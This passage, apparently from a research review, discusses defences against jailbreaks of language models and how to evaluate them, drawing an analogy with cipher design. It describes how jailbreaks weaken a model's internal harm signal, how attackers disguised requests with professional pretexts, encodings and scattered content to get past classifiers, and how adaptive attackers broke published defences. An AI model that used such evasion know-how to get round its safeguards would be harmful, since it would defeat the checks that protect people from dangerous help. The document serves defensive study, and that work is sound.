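| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. Qwen3Guard did block far fewer of the new harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B did not clearly get worse, since it missed nearly four-fifths of the harmful prompts in the public set too. Its apparent drop of 26 points comes from the different mix of prompts. Young's conclusion that every guardrail did substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too strong, although it holds for the guardrail with the best public score.

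Even for Qwen3Guard, the cause is uncertain. Young wrote the new prompts to hide harmful aims behind a professional or academic purpose, while many of the public prompts stated the harm openly. To measure the effect of contamination alone, a researcher would need new prompts as blunt as the public ones. Some of the new prompts also seem debatable. One published example asks which security measures protect against social engineering, which many people would think a guardrail should allow. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

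Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the more encouraging result in *AttentionSwitch*. Their defence leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken some of the model's internal components while the model reads a prompt. They trained it on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts for each of five open models, and tested it on 2,115 harmful prompts covering nine types of attack, one of which was a plain harmful request with no jailbreak.

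They trained separate versions, each on a single attack type, to see how much the choice of examples mattered. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Harmful examples used in training | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (undefended models) | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| Plain harmful requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG strings only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
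| Equal mix of all three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

A defence trained only on plain requests did almost as well as one trained on all three types, so in this experiment a developer did not need examples of a jailbreak to stop it.

AttentionSwitch caused only modest over-refusal, and the models still gave helpful answers to 97.7% of ordinary harmless prompts. When Obidov and colleagues instead fine-tuned the whole of each model on the same mix of 30 examples, the models rejected 96.1% of the attacks but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of the harmless prompts.

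The two studies may differ partly because they tested different things. A guardrail in Young's test had to judge from the prompt alone whether a request was harmful. Obidov and colleagues used models that already rejected most of the attacks, and trained the defence on the models' own refusals. The defence may have needed only to make the models refuse more reliably.

The attacks were also easier to recognise than Young's new prompts, which disguised the request. Six of the nine types add a computer-generated string to the request and leave it readable, so they are closer to one family than to six. Easier recognition cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the other types reword the request, and on these two the version trained on plain requests raised the average rejection rate from 53% to 94%.

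Obidov and colleagues took their harmful prompts from well-known public benchmarks. They kept the test prompts out of their own training data, but the developers of the five models may already have used the same benchmarks. The study therefore shows that the defence can carry over from plain requests to several established jailbreaks, but not how it would handle the kind of professional pretext that Young used. Young's study does not show whether retraining on plain requests would have helped the guardrails.

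The main test also used attacks prepared in advance. In a separate experiment, Obidov and colleagues let two of the attack types adapt to the models protected by the version trained on plain requests. On average, these models rejected about 95% of the two types in the main test and 85% when the attacks could adapt, so nearly three times as many got through. Undefended models rejected only 59% of attacks in the same experiment.

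## Can a defence target what jailbreaks have in common?

AttentionSwitch learned from plain harmful requests and still stopped several kinds of jailbreak, which suggests a possible answer to the cipher designers' warning. If very different jailbreaks all change the same thing inside a model, a defence that protects that thing could stop jailbreaks nobody has seen. The wide trail strategy in cipher design is a precedent, because it limits every differential trail, including those nobody has found.

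### The change that jailbreaks share

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token by a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared the activations for 352 harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 26 types of jailbreak, ranging from role-play to meaningless computer-generated strings.

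For each type $j$, they averaged the change in activations over 282 requests:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{282}\sum_{x}\left[h(x_j) - h(x)\right].$$

Here $h(x)$ stands for the model's activations in a middle layer at the end of a plain request $x$, and $x_j$ is the same request with the jailbreak applied. The resulting jailbreak vector describes how that type of jailbreak typically shifts the activations.

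Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when their directions are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. On the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the average similarity between jailbreak vectors ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Activations tend to cluster, which can make unrelated vectors look alike. To check for this, Ball and colleagues also built one vector for happiness and one for translating a request into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors were to each other. But neither control adds a long passage to the request, as many jailbreaks do, so some of the similarity may come from the added text.

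A second experiment is more convincing because it intervenes in the model. Ball and colleagues took jailbreaks that had worked and subtracted a jailbreak vector, usually one from a different type of jailbreak, from the activations as the model ran. On average, 5% or fewer of the attacks still succeeded on six of the seven models, and 14% did on Llama 3.2 3B. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left between 57% and 85% of the attacks working. Even a random disturbance therefore stops some jailbreaks, but subtracting the jailbreak vectors stopped far more.

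This crude form of the defence lowered scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, by up to 2.8 percentage points on three models, by up to 5 on the Llama models and by 16 on Qwen1.5 14B. Qwen was also the model on which almost no attacks still worked, so part of that success may reflect general damage to the model. Ball and colleagues expect that adjusting the strength and placement of the subtraction would reduce this loss.

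### A weaker signal of harm

The jailbreaks seem to be alike mainly in how they affect a model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Ball and colleagues found this signal by having ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one in mostly the same words, then averaging the difference in activations between the two versions. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activations on a harmless question can make the model refuse, so the signal affects refusal. On most of the models, successful jailbreaks clearly weakened the signal at the end of the request, just before the answer begins.

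Ball and colleagues then removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the subtraction. Every attack in the table had succeeded before they intervened.

| Model | Attacks still working: jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
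| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

Removing the harmfulness component from the vectors took away much of their effect on six models, though they still worked better than random vectors. On MPT 7B, it made almost no difference. Jailbreaks therefore seem to share something besides a weaker harm signal, unless the removal was incomplete, which Ball and colleagues consider possible. The signal is also a poor predictor of whether a jailbreak succeeds. One role-play jailbreak weakened it relatively little on Qwen and still succeeded on more than 95% of requests.

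The 26 jailbreak types covered a limited range of attacks. Ball and colleagues left out jailbreaks that take several turns and the encodings that Wei and colleagues had tested. An encoded request might work differently, because a model that has seen few refusals of encoded text may never produce a strong harm signal for a jailbreak to weaken. The three Llama models also resisted most of the jailbreaks, so their results come from only two or three types and at most 50 attacks per model.

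### Training a model to refuse without the signal

A model that relies heavily on one signal to refuse might become more robust if it learned to refuse without that signal. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar finding about the "refusal feature", the average difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Four kinds of attack weakened this feature in three open models, and restoring it to its usual strength largely stopped the attacks from working.

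Their training method removes the feature from the activations for some of the harmful requests and still trains the model to refuse them. If $p$ is the probability of removing it, training lowers

$$p\,L_{\text{refuse without feature}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{refuse}} + L_{\text{help}},$$

where each $L$ measures how far the model is from the target answers. The last term covers harmless requests and keeps the model useful. Because the feature shifts as the model changes, the method recomputes it every four training steps. Yu and colleagues used 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and another 150 that sound risky but are harmless. They needed no jailbreaks for training, so all four kinds of attack count as held-out families.

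Mistral 7B was the weakest of the three models at the start, and its results can be compared directly with those of R2D2, which trains a model against GCG strings.

| Training | GCG strings | Requests reworded by another model | Prompts from a genetic search | Human-written templates | Risky-sounding harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 92.4% |
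| Ordinary refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 88.4% |
| R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 80.0% |
| Refusal-feature training | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 88.4% |

Compared with ordinary refusal training, R2D2 cut the success rate of GCG by 35 percentage points but that of reworded requests by only 4, and it did slightly worse against human-written templates. The cipher designers would have expected this. However, R2D2 also helped a good deal against the genetic search, and on Llama 3 8B it reduced the success of reworded attacks more than that of GCG. Refusal-feature training did better than ordinary refusal training against all four attacks on Mistral and Llama, and against three of the four on Gemma 7B. Compared with the original models, it lowered the attacks' average success rate from 71% to 18% on Mistral, from 35% to 9% on Gemma and from 17% to 8% on Llama.

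The method did little harm to ordinary use. MMLU scores fell by less than a point or rose slightly. The share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that Mistral answered fell by 4 points, the same drop as with ordinary refusal training, and the other two models barely changed. That test had only 100 requests, and the 150 risky-sounding examples in the training data came from the same benchmark. The method also needs little compute, about one and a half forward passes through the model per training step, compared with more than 2,500 for R2D2, which has to run an attack as it trains.

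More than a quarter of the genetic-search attacks still worked on Mistral. On Llama, several successful attacks switched the conversation to another language or an informal English dialect. Yu and colleagues suggest that the feature missed these cases because they computed it from ordinary English instructions, and they recommend using more varied instructions.

*Steering Beyond the Support*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a defence that uses no example jailbreaks and does not rely on one fixed direction. The method starts from the activations of harmful requests the model refuses and simulates many ways a jailbreak might change them. It then trains a small steering component to push these simulated activations back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. On three models and six well-known attack families, attack success rates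 were mostly below 5%. As training went on, the simulated activations also covered more of the activations that real jailbreaks produce, which makes it more plausible that the simulation explains the improvement.

### A larger family, defined from the inside

All this evidence comes from jailbreaks that researchers already knew about. Yu and colleagues found the weakened feature in four kinds of attack, designed a defence around it, and tested the defence on the same four. They kept the attack prompts out of the training data, but the design already reflected how those attacks work.

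The comparison with the wide trail strategy fails here. A differential trail has an exact definition, so a proof can cover trails that nobody has found, but nobody has proved that a jailbreak must weaken the harm signal. The results on MPT 7B suggest that weakening it is not always what matters most. Jailbreaks that weaken it may be just one very large family, which researchers can recognise by its effect inside the model instead of its wording. A defence could stop that entire family and still miss other attacks, much as the bound on AES trails did not cover the Square attack.

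To check this, researchers could sort held-out jailbreaks by whether they weaken the model's internal signal. If a defence stops those that weaken it but does much worse on those that leave it intact, the defence is tuned to the signal. Similar results for both groups would suggest that it has learned something broader.

If an attack still works after training even though the signal stayed strong, the failure lies in the step from signal to refusal, and protecting the signal further would not help. Ball and colleagues offer this as one explanation for jailbreaks that succeed without weakening the signal much. The failures in other languages may instead have occurred because the measured signal reflected harm in standard English better than harm in general. If so, a more varied set of examples should fix them, but the defence would again depend on somebody having thought of the right examples.

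### Classifiers built from written rules

Successful jailbreaks also all end in a harmful answer, by definition. A classifier that recognises such answers can work regardless of how the attacker obtained them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built Anthropic's first guardrails on this idea after finding that fine-tuning models on successful attacks did not reliably generalise, for instance from text to code.

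The developers begin with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemistry, it permits explanations of school-level material and forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of prompts and answers for each category, and the developers then vary them by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The training data therefore still draws on known attacks, although the rules define the harm. One classifier, trained on this data, screens the user's prompt. Another scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway.

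Sharma and colleagues first invited outside testers to break a prototype. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

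A later version was far more practical. In a test on chemical-weapons questions, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The test included attacks with techniques and text changes that the developers had kept out of the training data, some entirely new and some designed to get past classifiers. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than a test with new wordings of familiar attacks. The result may slightly overstate the system's performance, because Sharma and colleagues had used their jailbreak dataset to choose the blocking thresholds. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and by more on harmless chemistry questions. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

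Human attackers then did better than the prepared tests. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a protected model for a week. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part and that the system held for five days. Over the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. They adapted well-known techniques, including encodings and role-play, to this defence, with the help of an automatic grader that a real attacker would not have.

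### Reading both sides of the conversation

Further tests exposed two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer to look innocent by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that judges the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced the computation needed by screening all traffic with a lighter check and passing only suspicious exchanges to the classifier.

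In the final version, the initial screen is a probe, a simple formula that takes little compute and scores the protected model's activations as the model writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores with almost equal weight. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

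| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Added compute, first generation = 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the evidence that the final system is the hardest to break is weak. If it were no better than the first generation, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. Experts outside the programme found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

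The probe reads the model's internal representations, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. Ball and colleagues found, however, that successful jailbreaks on older open models regularly shift those representations. Both can be right, because Ball and colleagues measured one direction, mostly around the end of the request, whereas the probe uses every layer and runs throughout the answer. When Cunningham and colleagues gave the probe fewer layers, it missed more attacks. The probe's mistakes also overlapped less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' mistakes did with each other. A defence that combines signals which fail in different cases depends less on any one of them, so it addresses the cipher designers' warning better than a defence based on a single feature.

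### Teaching the rules to the model

OpenAI has used written rules to train the model itself. Its deliberative alignment method, introduced in December 2024, teaches a reasoning model the text of OpenAI's safety policies and trains it to consult them in its reasoning before it answers. The model first trains on examples whose reasoning refers to the relevant policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that another model, given the policy, judges compliant.

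In principle, a model that works out what a request would give the user should be less sensitive to its wording. OpenAI reported that the policy training made models more resistant to jailbreaks, helped them generalise to unfamiliar cases and reduced over-refusal. The past-tense results for its reasoning models were more mixed, but those models differ in too many other ways for the results to isolate the effect of the training.

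### Rules and patches in use

Anthropic deployed such a defence with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. It trains the model's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign uses. The classifiers are designed to block the first two and also many low-risk requests, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only help that is unlikely to be dangerous. This margin resembles the spare rounds in a cipher, but its drawback is more refused requests instead of slower operation. At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions on average triggered any of the model's safeguards.

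Written rules did not end the need for patches. Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way to get past the cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic considered the technique minor because less capable models could find the same software flaws. At the end of June, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

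Rewriting the rules can also reduce over-refusal. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic described permitted uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and ambiguous content, but the announcement gives no before-and-after figure for jailbreaks.

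Anthropic also looks for misuse that its classifiers have let through. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that prompts Claude to assess the safety of the conversation after each reply. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June it has detected large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both missed.

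## How can a defence be tested against attacks nobody has catalogued?

A developer cannot test a defence on a jailbreak that nobody has invented. Instead, developers usually keep some known jailbreaks out of the training data and check whether the defence stops them, or invite people to attack the finished system. These tests can give very different results for the same defence, because the attacks are new to it in different ways.

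### Four ways to set up the test

For a random split, the developer pools all known jailbreaks, trains the defence on most of them and tests it on the rest. Every family of jailbreaks then appears in both sets, often as near-copies of one prompt with a different harmful request. The test therefore measures only how well the defence handles new wordings within families it was trained on.

Holding out a whole family of attacks is a stricter test than a random split. The developer removes, say, every role-play jailbreak from the training data and tests on role-play alone, then does the same for each of the other families. But if the developer counts stories and stage plays as separate families, holding out one leaves similar attacks in the training data, and the test is almost as easy as a random split.

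Splitting attacks by date avoids arguments about which ones belong to the same family. The developer trains the defence on jailbreaks published before a cut-off date and tests it on those published later. The later attacks are ones people actually invented, and they probably include many reworded old techniques and a few new ones. A published cipher goes through this test automatically, because it stays the same while new attacks appear. With a language model, the developer has to freeze one version and ensure that its initial training also ended before the cut-off, because otherwise the training data may include descriptions of the later attacks.

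The developer can also let an adaptive attacker work on the finished defence until something gets through or the budget runs out.

| Test design | What is new to the defence | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | The wording | Does the defence stop more variants of the jailbreaks already collected? |
| Held-out family | The technique | Does training on some techniques carry over to another? |
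| Split by date | Whatever people invented after the cut-off | How fast does the defence go out of date? |
| Adaptive attacker | The fit to this defence | Can somebody who studies the defence get past it, and at what cost? |

### One defence, three figures

Suppose a developer has collected equal numbers of jailbreaks from ten families. In a random split, the defence blocks 99% of the test attacks. The developer then retrains it ten times, leaving out a different family each time. The retrained versions block 95% of the left-out attacks for nine of the families but only 40% for the tenth, which might be encoded requests. The average is

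$$\frac{9 \times 95\% + 40\%}{10} = 89.5\%.$$

The 99% figure is the right one for predicting what happens when people copy existing jailbreaks from the internet and change a few words, but it is a poor guide to new techniques.

The 89.5% average estimates how often the defence would block attacks from an eleventh family, provided that family resembles one picked at random from the ten. But attackers don't pick at random. One who tries several unfamiliar techniques and keeps the most effective faces the 40% block rate, so 60% of their attempts get through. A defence that blocked 89.5% of attacks from every family would have the same average but be much safer against such an attacker.

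Repeated attempts make the difference larger. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker with a 60% chance per try has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, compared with 14% for an attacker with a 5% chance per try.

The 40% comes from a version of the defence that had never trained on encoded requests, whereas the version the developer releases has trained on all ten families. Only 1% of attacks got through in the random split, so even if all of them were encoded requests, the defence blocked about 90% of that family. The 40% indicates the danger from a technique that differs from the known ones as much as encoding differs from the other nine. The danger could be greater, because ten families are a small sample and an adaptive attacker might find something that works better than any of them.

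### When the attacker adapts

Many published tests use attacks prepared in advance. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Such an index is useful for comparing models, but developers can train against the common techniques.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* addresses part of this problem by keeping its test prompts private, so that models cannot memorise them in training. It takes its attacks from public competitions. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. However, an attacker can make more than one attempt and learn from the failures.

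*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences and found none of them robust. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Three of the defences bear directly on the cipher designers' warning, because their developers had trained models on examples of attacks and hoped the training would generalise.

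Several of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads. The researchers tested each defence alone, but commercial systems often combine several. They also gave the attackers a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence worked at all, not how much effort it took to break. The results are strong evidence against the original near-zero figures, but they do not measure how much effort an attack on a commercial product would take.

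A defence can look much stronger when a test counts only the attacker's first message. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another that works as an agent. The attacker sees the defender's earlier replies and can change its approach, while the defender treats each message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when the researchers counted only the first message, and 8.3–19.0% of the time, depending on the defender, when they allowed 15 rounds.

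Those figures do not separate adaptation from repetition. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time, which is in the middle of the reported range. Isolating the effect of adapting would require comparing the 15 rounds with 15 unrelated first messages. The distinction matters less to a developer who wants to know how often a persistent attacker gets through, and the first-message score greatly underestimates that rate in either case.

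The benchmark also includes a real case like the tenth family in the invented example. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. The 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure is wide, from 36% to 80%, but even its lower end is far above Opus's average. The ranking of the defenders also changed a lot between scenarios, with agreement of only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

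Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of them found alone. A test with a single automated attacker can therefore miss more than half of the attacks that a group of three would find.

### Why these tests are hard to design

Before language models, researchers studying attacks on AI mostly worked on image classifiers. Typically, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range, and succeeded if the classifier then gave the wrong label. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have made every part of this harder. Two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also worked on the study of 12 defences.

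The problem is harder to define. People disagree about which answers are harmful. An attacker can type anything, so there is no equivalent of the limit on pixels. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. For example, asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user has supplied produces harmful output but reveals no real weakness.

Rando and colleagues also write that the notion of a held-out test set "no longer really exists". A language model may have been trained on much of the internet, and developers rarely publish exactly what the training data contained. This weakens the first three test designs, because a developer can remove a family of attacks from the safety training without knowing whether earlier training data included it. It weakens the adaptive test much less, since the attacker only needs the defence to fail.

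Attacks and defences are also harder to work out for language models than for image classifiers. With images, an algorithm could search for the worst possible change and usually did better than a person. Researchers could sometimes prove that no change within the limit would fool the classifier. With language models, according to Rando and colleagues, people still found better attacks than automated methods did, and nobody could state precisely how secure any existing defence was.

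The results are then harder to score. One of their examples is a defence that uses the same judge as the test. Suppose an attack makes a model produce 100 harmful answers, and the judge flags 80 of them. The defence blocks those 80 and lets the other 20 through. The measured success rate is zero because the judge doesn't flag any of the 20, although a fifth of the harmful answers reached the attacker. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test on the same system.

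Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they are demonstrating a real danger or trying to advance the science. To advance the science, they recommend studying smaller problems with exact definitions. They admit that this may not be enough, since the pixel problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

Rando and colleagues report a more optimistic view, that jailbreaks may be a conceptually simpler problem than attacks on image classifiers because a defence only has to prevent certain behaviour, not get every label right. Others think several imperfect layers of protection could make misuse unlikely enough. Both views are easier to support for a narrow field such as chemical weapons, where a developer can list the questions a model must not answer, than for harm in general.

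### Measuring the effort

If an adaptive attacker will probably succeed eventually, it makes sense to measure how long that takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests in which government experts try to break the safeguards of leading companies' systems. By then, they had found universal jailbreaks in every system tested.

The report compares two systems released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in ten minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak, which then worked about as well as the known technique had on the earlier system. Apparently the later system could resist publicly known attacks but not a new one.

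This is real progress, but two systems are too few to show a trend. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas, and the experts often found it much easier to get other kinds of harmful help. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The AI Security Institute found little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much work companies had put into them. It also cautions that a model's compliance may not reflect the real risk, because the test does not measure whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

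Expert hours are an awkward measure of effort because they depend on the expert and the tools. If software takes over part of the search, the same jailbreak may need less of a person's time and more computing. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, measures effort in money instead. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers ran the same attacks on four leading models to estimate what a reliable jailbreak would cost. It cost under $300 for each of the two weakest models. For the other two, they found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

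Bounties are another way to estimate how much effort a jailbreak takes. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay people to report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, but doesn't pay for them. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that these two companies are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. If nobody claims a bounty, finding a jailbreak would probably have taken more effort than the reward was worth to the people who tried. This doesn't account for people who never tried or who would rather use a jailbreak than report it for a reward.

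### Rating the severity

Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, complains that companies listen to reports but dispute how serious they are, and decide alone when to fix the problem. An agreed scale would at least give both sides the same terms. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, proposed one. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it resembles the scoring system security teams use for software flaws, and that it rates jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how wide their scope is, and how easy they are to deploy.

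Anthropic had published an early draft of its own scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks in July, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, described as a way to help companies and governments discuss the risks. The draft has levels from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers add up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
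- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw would have been serious when no other tool could find it, but a jailbreak that does the same thing today is at level 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

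The last score measures how easily others could obtain a jailbreak. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0, and it gets the full score once it is public. So the rating can rise when a jailbreak becomes known, even though developers can then start training against it. This is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but the scale covers only reported jailbreaks and gives no estimate of how many others exist.

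In June the think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, should handle jailbreak reports. The agencies would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on models from different companies and assess its severity. Testing the variants would show whether a company had fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the reported wording.

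### When nobody finds a jailbreak

A single working jailbreak proves that a defence can fail. A failed search proves much less, though its value can be estimated. If testers make $n$ independent attempts and none succeeds, the highest success rate $p$ that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

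Even this modest limit holds only if the testers draw their attacks from the same pool as future attackers, and an adaptive attacker looks for attacks outside that pool. Failed attacks on a cipher likewise don't show that it will resist new kinds of attack, which is one reason cipher designers add a security margin.

A failed search for jailbreaks is more informative if the same search can succeed elsewhere. In FAR.AI's comparison, the attacks that produced no reliable jailbreak on the two strongest models produced hundreds on the two weakest, so incompetent attacks alone don't explain the failures. The results support the conclusion that the stronger models cost considerably more to break, but not that nobody can break them. The test doesn't cover attackers with more than $14,000 to spend.

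The result of a search also depends on its goal. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks and found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Gleave reports a jailbreak of that model. Both findings can be true if the jailbreak works only on some requests. The result can also depend on who searches, as it did when outside experts broke the two-classifier system that had survived Anthropic's bounty programme.

A failed search is also valid only for the version the testers attacked. A company may later retrain the model to reduce over-refusal, add a new ability or loosen a filter, and any of these changes could open a new gap. Attackers' tools also improve, so a search that was impractical in July may be feasible by December even if the model has not changed.

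## Where do fixed cipher rounds differ from learned behaviour?

A published cipher stays the same through years of attacks, whereas a developer may retrain a language model between tests. This and several other differences determine how much of the cipher designers' warning applies to safety training. Some make the warning more serious for models, and others make it less serious.

### What is written down

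AES has a description short enough to reason about, and its parts do separate jobs. Daemen and Rijmen proved how many S-boxes a four-round trail must activate without using the contents of the S-boxes, because the number depends only on the mixing. A model's weights specify it as exactly as a cipher is specified, and anyone who has them can calculate how likely the model is to give any particular answer. But nobody has a description of the model that is short enough to reason about, or can analyse its refusals part by part, so developers learn about them mainly by testing.

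Developers also lack an exact statement to prove. A cipher designer can define "no likely trail" precisely, but "refuses every harmful request" is not precise until someone decides which requests are harmful. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser said she didn't know what aligning a model with human values meant, since those values seemed to be "a moving target".

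This difference makes the warning stronger. Preneel and colleagues worried about ciphers that were proven secure against only one or two attacks. Refusal training has no such proof, even for the jailbreaks in the training data.

An exact specification also helps attackers. HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages, had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, using a symmetry that the reviewers had missed. NIST had not yet adopted HAWK, so the discovery endangered nobody. Public review of a cipher is supposed to find such weaknesses before adoption, and it depends on reviewers having the complete design.

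### Learning from an attack

A cipher stays the same while its attackers learn. DES was exactly as vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis in 1977 as in 1994. Kelsey and colleagues described a common pattern in which existing attacks do badly against a new kind of cipher until cryptanalysts understand what makes it strong.

What a model learns may apply well beyond its training examples. AttentionSwitch, for instance, stopped several kinds of jailbreak after training only on plain harmful requests. This is the best reason to think the warning applies less to models than to ciphers.

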